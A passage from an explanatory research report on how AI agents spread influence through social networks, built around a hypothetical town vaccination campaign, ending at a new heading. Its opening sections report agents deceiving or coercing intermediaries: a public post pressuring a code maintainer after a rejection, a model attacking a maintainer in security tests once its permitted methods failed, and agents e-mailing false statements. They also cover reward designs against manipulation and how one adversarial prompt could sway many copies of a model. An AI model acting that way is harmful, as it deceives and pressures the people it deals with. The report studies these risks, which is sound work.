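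The post was public and named its target, which makes it closer to what Smith and colleagues call coercion than to covert influence. Coercion works by threatening or imposing negative consequences. An agent can pressure a gatekeeper without deceiving them, so a rule that prohibited only false statements might not have prevented the post.

The episode also produced unintended diffusion. Within days of Shambaugh turning down a small code change, the technology news site Ars Technica covered the dispute and attributed quotations to him that he had never written. In a follow-up post reproduced by the AI Incident Database, he guessed that the journalists had used ChatGPT or a similar tool. His blog blocks such tools, so the software may have invented plausible quotations instead of retrieving real ones. Ars Technica withdrew the article.

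It is less certain that the agent acted alone. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* refers to an "alleged AI agent" and notes that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, contained a great deal of human activity posing as AI. If a person wrote the post or ordered the agent to write it, this was ordinary harassment by a person using a new tool.

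### How far a sceptic could take this

A sceptic could object that these settings are too artificial to predict how an agent would behave in a vaccination campaign. In cybersecurity tests, the model's task is to break into systems, so deception is much closer to the assigned work than it would be in such a campaign. Mythos 5 also had its usual safeguards off and faced a task that was nearly impossible within the rules. Järviniemi and colleagues say they have no evidence on whether their findings extend beyond cybersecurity challenges.

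The AI Village e-mails weaken this objection. Those agents had charitable goals and no hacking task, but most of the e-mails they tried to send contained false statements. Impossible tasks are also common outside laboratories. The mayor's target of 800 could be unreachable by honest means if more than 200 residents firmly oppose the vaccine, and the mayor's office might not know that when it sets the target.

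Role-play is a harder objection to dismiss, because some systems have good reason to think that nobody real is involved. In separate incidents during security tests, Anthropic found that Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, when a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. A model that believed this would have been mistaken, not necessarily indifferent to people. The replays weaken this explanation for Mythos 5. Given the same edited summary, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person when the researchers questioned it separately, yet it attacked when they let it continue the task. The replays don't rule out role-play, since they were themselves simulations. But an agent that wrongly treats real people as characters can harm them just as much.

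The cases are also few, and people noticed them because they were dramatic. Nine runs out of 43 is a high rate, but it comes from one model in one badly configured test. Nobody has measured how often an agent with ordinary safeguards would mislead a school secretary, and this test is weak evidence of that rate.

Agents sometimes deceive or pressure intermediaries without being told to, and the risk seems to rise when an intermediary stands in the way of the agent's goal. Mythos 5 turned to the maintainer after its permitted methods failed, and the matplotlib post followed a rejection. This suggests that the risk in the town is greatest when the secretary says no.

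### Removing the reward for changing minds

A designer could try to remove the incentive to manipulate. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt propose giving an agent no credit for gains it makes through certain parts of the world, which they call the "delicate state". People's beliefs are a natural example.

Let $a$ be the agent's action, $B(a)$ the secretary's beliefs after that action, and $V$ the resulting number of vaccinations. An ordinary objective is

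$$E\big[V(a, B(a))\big]$$

A path-specific objective replaces the secretary's actual beliefs with those she would have had under some default action $a_0$:

$$E\big[V(a, B(a_0))\big]$$

Suppose the default is to do nothing, in which case the secretary hears about the campaign elsewhere and sends the notice with probability 0.2. Suppose also that a minibus would lead to 10 more vaccinations regardless of what she believes.

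| Action | Ordinary objective | Path-specific objective |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 6 |
| Honest request | 12 | 6 |
| False claim of approval | 27 | 6 |
| Minibus | 16 | 16 |

An agent with this objective no longer gains anything from the lie, so it would hire the minibus. But it gains nothing from the honest request either, because the objective treats all influence on the secretary's beliefs alike, truthful or not.

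Treating everyone's beliefs as part of the delicate state is awkward when persuasion is the legitimate task, because a network intervention works mostly by changing what people think and having them talk to others. The agent would get no credit when the hairdresser recommends the vaccine to her clients. It would then have no reason to choose seeds, and would be left arranging transport and appointments.

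A designer could protect only some beliefs, such as those about who approved the notice or how many neighbours support the campaign. Beliefs about the vaccine would still count towards the score. The agent would then have no reason to invent endorsements but could still gain by exaggerating the vaccine's benefits. This approach also requires a diagram that separates one belief from another, and Carroll and colleagues warn that the boundaries between people's beliefs and preferences may not be clear enough to draw one.

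The choice of default could also remove the agent's incentive to embellish, though nobody appears to have tested this in a network intervention. The mayor's office could write one honest message, send it to everyone the agent contacts, and make that the default. The honest request would then count in full, giving a score of 12 whatever the agent added, so the agent would gain nothing by embellishing. Tailoring arguments to individuals added little persuasion in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, so losing it may matter little. But a fixed message also gives up the back-and-forth of conversation, which added much more.

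Calculating the new score is difficult too, because nobody observes what the secretary would have believed if the agent had acted differently. The designer has to estimate that belief with a model of how people form beliefs, and errors in the model could restore the incentive to manipulate. Even a perfect calculation would only remove the reward for manipulation. An agent that had learned to manipulate people from human writing, or from earlier training on other tasks, might keep doing so.

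## What changes when the intermediaries are AI agents?

Nearly every intermediary described so far has been a person. But if the hairdresser lets a personal agent sort her messages, that agent decides whether she sees what the mayor's agent sends. When she tells her clients about the vaccination morning, their agents may shorten the message or drop it. Agents already deal with one another in other settings. *Disentangling interaction and bias effects in opinion dynamics of large language models* (Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann, 2026) mentions agents that negotiate contracts, and *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) counts over two million registered agents on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents.

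Researchers have mostly studied networks made up entirely of language models. Their experiments show what can happen among the agents in the middle of a chain, but they don't follow a message from one person through several agents to another person.

### How opinions average out

In Morris DeGroot's 1974 model, each member of a network repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of other members' opinions:

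$$b_i(t+1) = \sum_j W_{ij}\, b_j(t)$$

Here $b_i(t)$ is member $i$'s opinion in round $t$, and $W_{ij}$ is the weight $i$ gives to $j$. Each member's weights add up to 1 and may include some weight on their own current opinion. In 1990 Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen added an anchor, which keeps pulling members back towards their starting opinion with a strength $a_i$ between 0 and 1:

$$b_i(t+1) = a_i\, b_i(0) + (1-a_i) \sum_j W_{ij}\, b_j(t)$$

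If a resident starts at 40 on a 100-point scale and all her contacts stay at 80, she ends at 80 under DeGroot's rule. If she is anchored to her starting opinion with strength 0.5, she ends at 60.

Averaging can make a group more accurate than its members, depending on who carries the weight. Suppose 100 agents estimate how many doses the clinic needs, and their errors are independent with variance $s^2$. If all the estimates count equally, the group's estimate has variance $s^2/100$. If one agent carries half the weight and the other 99 share the rest, the variance is

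$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 s^2 + 99\left(\tfrac{1}{198}\right)^2 s^2 \approx \frac{s^2}{4}$$

so the group does only about as well as four independent agents.

A hub can gain that much weight without anyone intending it. Suppose 99 agents have ties only to the hub, and every agent gives half its weight to its own current estimate and splits the rest equally among its contacts. Each agent's starting estimate then counts in proportion to the number of contacts that agent has, so the hub's gets $99/198$, or half, of the total weight.

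### Seeing a message and being moved by it

DeGroot's rule assumes that members take in everything their contacts send. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, drop this assumption, because a language model may use only part of the text it receives. They distinguish visible exposure, meaning what an agent could read, from realized influence, meaning what actually changes its answer. Each source $j$ has a score $s_{ij}$ for agent $i$, which combines how much $i$ receives from $j$ with how central $j$ is in the network. The source's share of the influence on $i$ is

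$$C_{ij} = \frac{s_{ij}^{1/\beta}}{\sum_k s_{ik}^{1/\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ is the "attention width". If three sources have scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the top source has 50 per cent of the influence at $\beta = 1$, 81 per cent at $\beta = 0.3$ and 39 per cent at $\beta = 3$.

Liu and colleagues prove that if attention is narrow enough and all the other agents have the same top source, the group is worth at most eight independent agents, no matter how large it is. Wide attention removes that limit, but a group gets the full benefit of its size only if all its members have the same number of contacts.

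In one test, 24 copies of the model Qwen2.5-7B each held a different clue to a puzzle, and the researchers put a confident agent with the wrong answer at the hub. They controlled attention by choosing which messages each agent received. Widening attention raised the group's accuracy by 64 percentage points in this test, and by 61 points in a game where 16 agents tried to identify a hidden enemy. Because the researchers controlled attention, these tests don't show how narrow the attention of ordinary agents is.

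They also tried reducing a source's weight as its share of the group's attention grew. When attention was narrow, this raised accuracy from 10 to 61 per cent in the puzzle but only from 5 to 18 per cent in the game.

By inference, hubs could be more valuable targets among agents than the research on random seeding suggests. A few extra random seeds can replace a hub when any one of them can start a large cascade, but they may have little effect if every agent mainly follows the hub.

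### Influence through relays

*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* examines whether agents pass on influence without being told to persuade. Its 4,400 runs used four OpenAI and Google models, 55 policy statements and five network maps from Twitter with 18 to 42 members each. One or two agents in each network were told to persuade the rest. After each of ten rounds, the researchers measured the other agents' stances on a scale from 0 to 1.

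When two persuaders competed, the roughly 50 messages an agent saw directly from one side were associated with a total shift of 0.16 to 0.32 towards that side. Other agents' relays of the opposing persuader's position were associated with a further shift of 0.015 to 0.053. Relays of the supporting persuader's position had a clear effect in only two of the four models. Influence passed through intermediaries, but its effect was usually much weaker than that of direct contact.

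With only one persuader, the number of messages an agent saw barely predicted its next change of stance. Yet in the four sparser networks, 69 to 83 per cent of agents moved towards the persuader over the whole run. The researchers had based each agent's starting stance on its closeness to the persuader, so the effects of exposure and position are hard to separate.

Only 0.18 per cent of the agents' messages stated a reversal of stance, so someone reading the conversations would have missed most of the changes.

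### Movement without a campaign

Agents can change their stance even when nobody is trying to persuade them. Nasim and Fay (2026), in *Competing Influence in LLM Populations*, ran 992 simulations in which 30 agents with different personas repeatedly rewrote short opinions after reading one another's. With no campaign, the average stance moved by up to 0.15 on a scale from −1 to 1, away from the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism and towards the claim that vaccination has reduced child mortality. On the autism claim, this drift accounted for about two fifths of the change when two campaigns competed. Opinions also became more alike on all eight topics, with their variance falling by 29 to 45 per cent.

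The campaign agents, which ran on Claude Sonnet 5, didn't always argue for their assigned side. When Nasim and Fay told one to argue that the MMR vaccine causes autism, 97 per cent of its messages argued the opposite. In a network of such agents, the first to receive a false rumour about the town's vaccine might not pass it on. But this protection depends on how developers train the model. Brockers and colleagues found that further training on opinionated statements, including misinformation, shifted the stance that a model's discussions settled on.

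Nasim and Fay also tested when to spend a limited budget. Two campaigns each sent 250 messages about whether economic growth can be fully separated from carbon emissions. The side arguing that full separation is possible gained 0.15 by going early when its opponent went late, but only 0.06 when both went early and 0.03 when both went late. Its opponent did better by matching its schedule when that was early or late. No pair of schedules was stable, because one side could always gain by switching. When the researchers replaced the language models with numerical agents that averaged similar opinions, both sides did best by waiting until the end. The result for language models is tentative, since most combinations of schedules had only eight runs, but it suggests that timing rules from older models may not carry over to AI agents.

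### One voice or many?

In *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) placed 80 coordinated agents among 200 simulated people to argue against the majority view. Opposition to capitalism rose by 33.2 percentage points and opposition to abortion by 12.5, but opposition to feminism rose by only 0.5. On abortion, 20 agents had no detectable effect, but an effect began to appear with 40.

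This result looks like evidence of a critical number of agents, but more agents also write more posts. In another simulation, He and colleagues placed one agent among 50 simulated people. Opposition reached 42.9 per cent when everyone could see the agent's posts, compared with 10.4 per cent when nobody could. Reach may therefore matter more than the number of accounts.

The experiments in *Opinion Polarization in LLM-Based Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi, Shirzadi and Zehmakan, 2026) have a similar problem. Two to six manipulators increased polarization, measured as the variance of opinions, and had the largest effect when spread across communities. But the manipulators also posted more often than other agents. The variance included their own extreme opinions, so part of the increase was automatic. Countermeasures such as neutral moderators and filters for extreme posts reduced polarization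 but generally didn't return it to its original level.

Usman and Williamson (2026), in *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, varied the number of hostile accounts but held their total reach constant. Their 448 preregistered trials used seven models with at most 14 billion parameters each. In the trials with an attack, 12 ordinary agents each saw one hostile post per round for five rounds, either from the same account every time or from four accounts in rotation.

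In the main group of models, four accounts moved agents 0.057 points further than one account did, on a scale from −3 to 3 (95 per cent interval −0.009 to 0.125). In the larger models, four accounts moved agents 0.040 points less than one did (−0.113 to 0.035). Neither difference is clearly distinguishable from zero, and even the upper end of the first interval is only an eighth of a point.

This is evidence against the idea that accounts persuade agents by their number alone. Several accounts can still do more damage than one by reaching more readers. The trials also can't show whether agents need reinforcement from several sources, as people do in a complex contagion, because no agent saw two hostile accounts in the same round.

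### The same network, different models

Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026), in *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, had 100 agents on each of five networks debate in pairs whether a ship is still the same ship after all its parts have been replaced. Half began by strongly agreeing and half by strongly disagreeing. Agents running on Llama 3.2 3B moved towards agreement, and did so fastest when most ties joined opposite camps. Agents running on Gemma 3 4B barely moved on any network unless the researchers told them how opinion was divided among their contacts. An estimate of how easily one model changes its stance may therefore be useless for another.

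*Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) reports equally large differences in how easily a minority could overturn a convention. Randomly paired agents each chose a name and scored points if their choices matched. Groups of 24 settled on a shared name without central coordination. The researchers then added committed agents that always used a rival name.

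Committed agents had to make up between 2 and 67 per cent of the group to win over the rest, depending on the model and the name. The lower figure is one agent in a group of 48. Ashery and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which the threshold for people was 25 per cent. With Llama 3.1, one of the two names was so unstable that the group abandoned it even when there were no committed agents.

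Tests of single agents would not have revealed this, because the models had no detectable initial preference between the two names. One appeared only after agents had built up different memories of which choices had matched.

### Copies that give in together

In a human village, an argument that fails with one person may persuade a neighbour. If the residents' agents are copies of one model, they may have correlated susceptibility, meaning that the same message works on all of them or none. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that a single adversarial prompt could trigger every agent in such a group at once.

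Correlation undermines averaging even when no hub dominates. If the errors of any two agents have correlation $\rho$, giving $n$ agents equal weight produces a variance of

$$\frac{s^2}{n}\bigl[1 + (n-1)\rho\bigr]$$

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) puts $\rho$ at about 0.68 for copies of the same model, so ten copies are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. With 100 copies, the variance would be about $0.68s^2$, roughly 2.7 times the $s^2/4$ of the group with a dominant hub.

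Mixing models helps only partly. In the same experiments, the correlation between different models was 0.40, while *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports 0.74 to 0.82 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds higher correlation among larger models and among models from the same company. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that such estimates depend on which models and questions researchers choose, and on what they count as independence.

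These studies measured shared mistakes, so we can only infer that the same messages would also persuade different models. Suppose a message has a 10 per cent chance of persuading each of 400 residents, independently of the others. It will persuade about 40 of them, and rarely fewer than 28 or more than 52. In the extreme case where it has to persuade 400 agents that all respond alike, it has a 10 per cent chance of persuading all of them and a 90 per cent chance of persuading none.

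A single message still persuades 40 agents on average, but a sender that tries ten different messages, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of success, has a 65 per cent chance of persuading all 400. It could also test the messages on its own copy of the model before contacting anyone. It would hardly matter which agents it contacted first, because one successful message would work on every agent that received it. Real agents have different users, instructions and memories, so they would respond less uniformly. Correlation could also protect the town if every copy rejected the same false rumour.

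### Do simulated people behave like people?

These experiments provide direct evidence about AI agents, though they mostly used small or older models. They are much weaker evidence about people. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends using such simulations to generate hypotheses and pre-test field experiments, not to replace field experiments.

Some researchers have checked simulations against human data. A study by He and colleagues based its simulated users on the histories of real Reddit users. The simulated users scored 0.68 on a measure of how well they adopted their assigned starting stances, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.39 for a baseline. Their later changes of stance also resembled the real users' changes more closely than the baseline's did. But this doesn't show that the real users would have responded to 80 coordinated agents as the simulated ones did.

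*Simulating hashtag dynamics with networked groups of generative agents* (2025) compares the output of four models more directly with controlled experiments on human networks and with posts on Twitter. Nasim and Fay also cite DEBATE, a benchmark built from human discussions of more than 100 topics, on which groups of language models converged too much.

The models' default stances are another problem. Brockers and colleagues tested six models by having pairs of agents discuss 12 topics. In most models, the strongest influence on an agent was the model's default stance on the topic, not the other agent's arguments. The arguments mattered more in GPT-4o and Grok, the most capable models tested. On questions with a scientific consensus, including whether vaccination is necessary, the default stances were close to that consensus.

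A simulated rehearsal of the mayor's campaign could therefore be misleading. The simulated residents would tend to accept the vaccine with or without the campaign, and to agree with one another too readily. If the mayor's office credited the campaign with all the resulting acceptance, it would probably overestimate how many real residents it could win over.

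## Which experiments can detect the effects on people the agent never contacted?

Simulated residents may not respond as real ones do, so measuring an agent's effect on a town requires an experiment with real people. Companies usually run an A/B test, which gives a product to a random half of the people and compares the two halves. When people influence one another, an A/B test can show a gain even if the product makes the town as a whole worse off.

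### A gain of 4 that hides a loss of 2

Suppose the mayor's office offers residents an agent that answers questions about the clinic, then gives everyone a 20-point quiz. Residents score 10 if neither they nor any of their contacts have the agent. Having it adds 4 points. But people who have it stop swapping news with their friends, so each resident also loses 6 points times the share of their contacts who have it. Resident $i$'s score is

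$$Q_i = 10 + 4z_i - 6s_i$$

where $z_i$ is 1 for a resident who has the agent (a "treated" resident) and 0 for anyone else, and $s_i$ is the share of $i$'s contacts who have it.

If a random half of the town gets the agent, about half of each person's contacts have it. Treated residents average $10 + 4 - 3 = 11$ and untreated residents $10 - 3 = 7$, so the A/B test measures a gain of 4. But if everyone had the agent, the average would be $10 + 4 - 6 = 8$, which is 2 points lower than the average of 10 if nobody had it.

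The cause is interference. The untreated half should show what the town would be like without the agent, but the agent has already lowered their scores by 3 points. *Graph Cluster Randomization* (Ugander, Karrer and colleagues, 2013) compares an A/B test to observing two parallel universes, one where everybody has the product and one where nobody does. The comparison holds for a search engine's colour scheme, which affects only the person looking at it, but not for a social product, because people in one group influence people in the other.

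The gain of 4 does measure something real, which is how much better one resident does by having the agent when half the town has it. Each resident therefore has a reason to want the agent even though the town would do better without it. To decide whether to introduce the agent, the office needs the total effect:

$$\tau = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[Q_i(\text{everyone treated}) - Q_i(\text{nobody treated})\big]$$

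Interference can also make an experiment underestimate a benefit. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) cites a Facebook experiment during an American election. Showing users that others had voted produced 60,000 extra votes directly and another 280,000 through their friends. Counting only the direct effect would have missed more than four fifths of the extra votes.

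### Randomising whole towns

The simplest remedy is to randomise towns instead of people. If the office gives the agent to everyone in 20 randomly chosen towns and to nobody in 20 others, the averages are 8 and 10, and the difference is the true total effect. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* describes trials that randomise whole communities. They rely on the assumption of "partial interference", meaning that people affect others in their own group but nobody outside it.

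This comparison can't show how the 2-point loss came about. A fully treated town has no untreated residents, so an agent that harms its users and affects nobody else could produce the same loss.

When an agent chooses its own seeds, comparing the residents it didn't contact with everyone in the other towns would be misleading. If the agent writes to the most sociable people, the rest will be less sociable than average, and they might have scored differently even without the agent.

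The office could avoid this by choosing a random quarter of residents in all 40 towns and barring the agent from contacting them. The agent could still influence these residents through their friends. Comparing their scores between the two sets of towns would measure that spillover, because the barred residents would differ only by chance and by the agent's presence. This design adapts the partial population experiment to an agent that picks its own targets. The hospital chatbot study tested for spillovers in a similar way.

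### Varying the share of people treated

A saturation design also shows how the spillover changes as more people get the agent. Michael Hudgens and Elizabeth Halloran set out its statistical basis in 2008. Researchers randomly assign each town a share of people to treat, then randomly choose that share of its residents. In the quiz example, the averages would be:

| Share treated | Treated residents | Untreated residents | Whole town |
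|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 10 | 10 |
| 25% | 12.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 11 | 7 | 9 |
| 75% | 9.5 | 5.5 | 8.5 |
| 100% | 8 | – | 8 |

Treated residents score 4 points higher than untreated ones in every mixed town, so an A/B test inside any of these towns would give the same wrong impression. The spillover appears only when researchers compare untreated residents across towns. The untreated average falls from 10 to 5.5.

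*Optimal Design of Experiments in the Presence of Interference* (Baird, Bohren and colleagues, 2017) calls an effect "diversionary" when treated people gain at the expense of untreated people. Its example is job training where the number of jobs is fixed. Trainees find work more often, but only by taking jobs that others would have had, so the total effect is zero.

Spillovers don't always grow in proportion to the share of people treated. Baird and colleagues point out that vaccination substantially protects unvaccinated people only once enough others have had the vaccine. A trial that vaccinated 10 per cent of people in some towns and 20 per cent in others could miss this effect.

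If the relationship is roughly linear, two shares are enough to estimate it, and they should be far apart. With 100 people surveyed per town and a modest similarity between neighbours, the best pair is about one eighth and seven eighths, according to the formula of Baird and colleagues. Detecting a curve requires at least three shares.

The share of people treated must be calculated over the whole town, not only the people in the study. If the office recruits 100 of 1,000 residents and gives the agent to 50 of them, the share is 5 per cent, even though half the participants have the agent. Any spillover would probably be too small to detect.

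The Honduran health education trial used a saturation design with eight shares, but *Defining and Estimating Outcomes Directly Averted by a Vaccination Program* (2025) notes that researchers rarely run such two-stage trials.

### Why the number of towns matters

People in the same town tend to resemble one another, so surveying more of them adds less information than surveying another town. Suppose half the towns have no agent and half treat 50 per cent of residents. In standard deviations, the standard error of the estimated spillover on untreated people is

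$$\sqrt{\frac{4n\rho + 6(1-\rho)}{nC}}$$

where $C$ is the number of towns, $n$ is the number of people surveyed in each, and $\rho$ is the correlation between two people from the same town. This is a special case of a formula that Baird and colleagues derive.

With 40 towns, 100 people surveyed per town and $\rho = 0.05$, the standard error is 0.080. Surveying 1,000 people per town lowers it only to 0.072, whereas doubling the number of towns and keeping 100 people per town lowers it to 0.057.

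The 40-town trial would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a spillover of about 0.22 standard deviations. That would be a large effect, since eight weeks of covert persuasion moved the chatbot's own users by only 0.034 standard deviations. Even if the spillover were as large as this direct effect, detecting it with the same design would take about 1,700 towns. A trial of ordinary size can therefore rule out large harms to people the agent never contacted, but a null result would be little evidence against small ones.

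Spreading the towns across more treatment shares makes each comparison less precise. Baird and colleagues show that varying the share of people treated lets researchers measure how spillovers grow, but also makes the simple comparison between treated people and people in untreated towns less precise. An office that mainly wants to know whether untreated people are affected at all should use few shares and many towns.

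### When there are no separate towns

Users of a social media platform belong to one connected network, so researchers have no separate groups to randomise. In graph cluster randomisation, they divide the network into clusters of people with many ties to one another, then randomly assign each whole cluster to treatment or control.

Ugander and colleagues want to find people whose surroundings resemble one of the two universes, where either everyone is treated or no one is. A strict rule might count a treated person only if all their contacts are treated too. If the researchers toss a separate coin for each person, someone with 10 contacts has a 1 in 2,048 chance of meeting this rule. If they instead toss one coin for each cluster of people, and that person and all their contacts fall into just two clusters, the chance is 1 in 4.

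The analysis weights each qualifying person by 1 divided by their chance of qualifying, to make up for how rarely some people qualify. Someone with a 1 in 2,048 chance would get a weight of 2,048 and could swing the whole result. Ugander and colleagues prove that the variance of the estimate can grow exponentially with the number of contacts when researchers assign treatment to each person independently. If researchers assign treatment by suitable clusters instead, and the network's neighbourhoods don't expand too fast, the variance grows at most in proportion to the number of contacts.

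Ties between clusters still cause bias. In the quiz example, if a share $w$ of each person's contacts are in the same cluster, and the researchers treat half of the clusters, comparing the two sets of clusters gives an average difference of

$$4 - 6w$$

If 80 per cent of contacts are in the same cluster, the estimate is a loss of 0.8, much smaller than the true loss of 2. If only half are, the estimate is a gain of 1.

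Real networks can be hard to divide into separate clusters. At Caltech, one of several university networks examined in *Randomized Graph Cluster Randomization* (2020), the average person is within two ties of 64 per cent of the network and within three ties of 96 per cent. A cluster large enough to contain all of that person's friends of friends would contain most of the network. Larger clusters reduce bias but leave fewer clusters to compare.

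*Design and analysis of experiments in networks* (Eckles, Karrer and Ugander, 2014) found in simulations that assigning treatment by clusters of connected people could greatly reduce bias without adding too much variance, especially when social influence was strong and people's friends tended to know each other. Changing how treatment was assigned helped more than changing the analysis. Counting only people whose contacts mostly had the same treatment as they did reduced bias further, but often made the estimate so imprecise that the simpler analysis had less error overall.

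Cluster randomization estimates the total effect of treating everyone, but it doesn't separate the effect on people who use the agent from the effect on their contacts.

### Sorting people by what reached them

*Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference* (Aronow and Samii, 2013) uses an exposure mapping, which sorts people by how the treatment could have reached them. A simple mapping has four categories, based on whether a person has the agent and whether any of their contacts do. Researchers can then estimate the spillover by comparing untreated people who have a treated contact with untreated people who have none.

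A direct comparison of those two groups would be misleading. People with more contacts are more likely to know a treated person, so the comparison would largely be between popular and unpopular people. If each resident has a 10 per cent chance of getting the agent, somebody with two contacts has a 19 per cent chance of knowing a treated person, while the hairdresser, with 60 contacts, has a 99.8 per cent chance.

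Because the researchers ran the lottery, they can calculate each person's chance $\pi_i(d)$ of landing in category $d$. They then estimate the average outcome in that category as

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\,\text{in category}\,d}\frac{Q_i}{\pi_i(d)}$$

A person with two contacts, one of them treated, is weighted more than five times as heavily as the hairdresser, to make up for how rarely people with two contacts have a treated one. People with no contacts can never have a treated one, so the researchers must leave them out of the comparison.

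The method depends on choosing the right categories. If the agent's influence reaches friends of friends, the "no treated contact" group includes people it has already affected. Eckles and colleagues explain that this is likely, because influence soon travels further than one tie if people respond to what their contacts did last week and those contacts responded to their own contacts the week before. The categories also don't show how the influence travelled. A client's quiz score could fall because the hairdresser gave her wrong information or because the two stopped talking.

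Experiments are also harder to interpret when an AI agent chooses its own seeds, because nobody knows how likely it was to choose someone else. A lottery could set those chances. For example, if the agent proposed 80 people and a random number generator approved 40 of them, each proposed person would have a 50 per cent chance of hearing from the agent. The results would show what happens when the agent contacts the kind of people it wants to contact, which is what the office needs to know.

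### Testing whether there is any spillover

Researchers may first want to know whether interference exists at all. Athey, Eckles and Imbens (2015), in *Exact P-values for Network Interference*, give a test that works for any network and any sample size. In the town, it would run as follows:

1. Choose a random set of residents, called focal units, and look only at their quiz scores.
2. Measure how strongly those scores are related to the number of treated contacts each focal resident has.
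3. Keep the focal residents' own treatment fixed, and redraw everyone else's treatment using the original lottery.
4. Calculate the relationship again, repeat this many times, and count how often it is at least as strong as in the real data.

If other people's treatment makes no difference, the focal residents would have had the same scores in every redraw, and the real relationship should look typical of the redraws. If only 12 of 1,000 redraws match or exceed it, the p-value is 0.012 and interference is the likelier explanation.

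The same approach can test for effects beyond direct contacts if researchers also keep the treatment of the focal residents' contacts fixed and redraw only everyone else's. If they replace the quiz score with whether a person has heard a particular claim, they can test whether a message spreads beyond the seeds' contacts.

A p-value shows whether there is evidence of spillover but not how large the spillover is. *ML-assisted Randomization Tests for Detecting Treatment Effects in A/B Experiments* (2025) uses machine learning to look for more complicated patterns in the scores. The test remains valid because it compares the real result with results from redraws of the same random assignment.

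Martin Saveski and colleagues proposed another check in 2017, which runs two experiments side by side. Researchers randomly split the network's clusters into two sets, then treat individuals at random in one set and whole clusters at random in the other. If people don't affect one another, both experiments should produce the same estimate of the treatment's effect, apart from chance.

In the quiz example, with 80 per cent of contacts in the same cluster, the individual experiment gives 4 and the cluster experiment gives −0.8. The gap of −4.8 shows that the spillover is negative. Researchers can also calculate its full size if it grows linearly with the share of contacts treated and they know the share of ties inside clusters. Dividing −4.8 by 0.8 gives a full spillover of −6, and adding the direct gain of 4 gives a total effect of −2. *Causal Inference under Network Interference Using a Mixture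 of Randomized Experiments* (2023) develops an unbiased estimate from this kind of mixed design.

### Encouraging somebody's friends

Researchers can measure how much one adopting contact influences a person by randomly encouraging some people's contacts to adopt and then observing the people themselves. The phone-coupon trial used this design, called peer encouragement.

Suppose an agent encourages a random half of the region's hairdressers to get vaccinated. Their vaccination rate rises by 10 percentage points, and their clients' rate rises by 0.5 points. Dividing 0.5 by 10 suggests that one hairdresser's vaccination raises a client's chance of getting vaccinated by 5 percentage points.

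The division is valid only if the encouragement affects clients solely through the hairdresser's decision about the vaccine. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that encouragement could also change what people say to each other. This was a small concern for a marketing message about mobile data, but it is a larger one for an agent that composes its own arguments, because a hairdresser who refuses the vaccine may still repeat a false claim she heard from the agent. The calculation would wrongly attribute any resulting change among her clients to the hairdressers who got vaccinated.

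Traceable codes can show where a message went. Lee and colleagues spotted the four leaked coupon codes because customers had activated them 10 to 50 times as often as other codes. In a trial of an agent, leaked codes would directly record unintended diffusion, but codes can't track a rumour that people retell in their own words.

### Comparing ways of choosing seeds

The reweighting method of Chin and colleagues can compare ways of choosing seeds using data from an existing experiment. In their analysis, it sometimes made the data as informative as a sample more than four times as large. But it works only if the seeds that the new strategy would choose were also possible choices in the original experiment. Each village in the Malawian trial had at most four possible sets of seeds, so the trial's data can't be used to estimate how well random seeding would have worked.

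An agent that always picks the 40 people with the highest predicted influence leaves equally uninformative records. If it chose partly at random and recorded each person's chance of selection, researchers could later estimate how a different way of choosing would have changed any outcome they had measured, including harm to people who were never seeds.

### Using time instead of a network map

Most of these methods need a map of the network or a set of separate groups. Causal message passing needs neither, because it estimates effects from how outcomes change as the share of treated people changes.

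In the quiz example, the town's average score is $10 - 2p$ when a share $p$ of residents have the agent. If the office extends the agent from 10 per cent of residents to 30 and then 50, the average falls from 9.8 to 9.4 and then 9.0. Continuing the line to 100 per cent gives 8, the right answer, without anyone knowing who is friends with whom. (This simplified version could mistake a change in local news for a spillover, so towns with no agent would be a useful check.)

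The full method models the whole spread of outcomes across the population:

$$X_{t+1} = f_t(X_t, W_{t+1})$$

where $X_t$ is the distribution of outcomes in period $t$ and $W_{t+1}$ is the distribution of treatments in the next period. Researchers calculate summary figures for each period, such as averages and measures of spread, and use them to estimate $f_t$. They then run the estimated model forward twice, once with everybody treated and once with nobody treated, and take the difference.

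*Validating Causal Message Passing Against Network-Aware Methods on Real Experiments* (Tan, Shirani and colleagues, 2026) tested causal message passing on two field experiments, one with about 7,000 service providers and the other with about 4,000, all in a role similar to that of ride-hailing drivers. It compared the results with those from a method that used records of who had served whom and from a basic analysis that ignored interference.

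The two methods that allowed for interference gave the same direction of effect for all three outcomes in both experiments. They also gave the same result on statistical significance for the outcome that would decide whether to launch the change. In the larger experiment, both showed that this outcome got worse by a statistically significant amount, which the basic analysis did not detect.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. Nobody knows the true effects in these experiments, so both methods could be wrong in the same way. The methods gave different results on significance in three of the six comparisons. Tan and colleagues also studied only providers eligible for the treatment and left out effects on ineligible providers, whose position most resembles that of people an agent never contacts.

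The method also assumes that people influence one another in much the same way throughout the experiment. An agent that keeps changing its approach could break that assumption.

### An agent that learns during the trial

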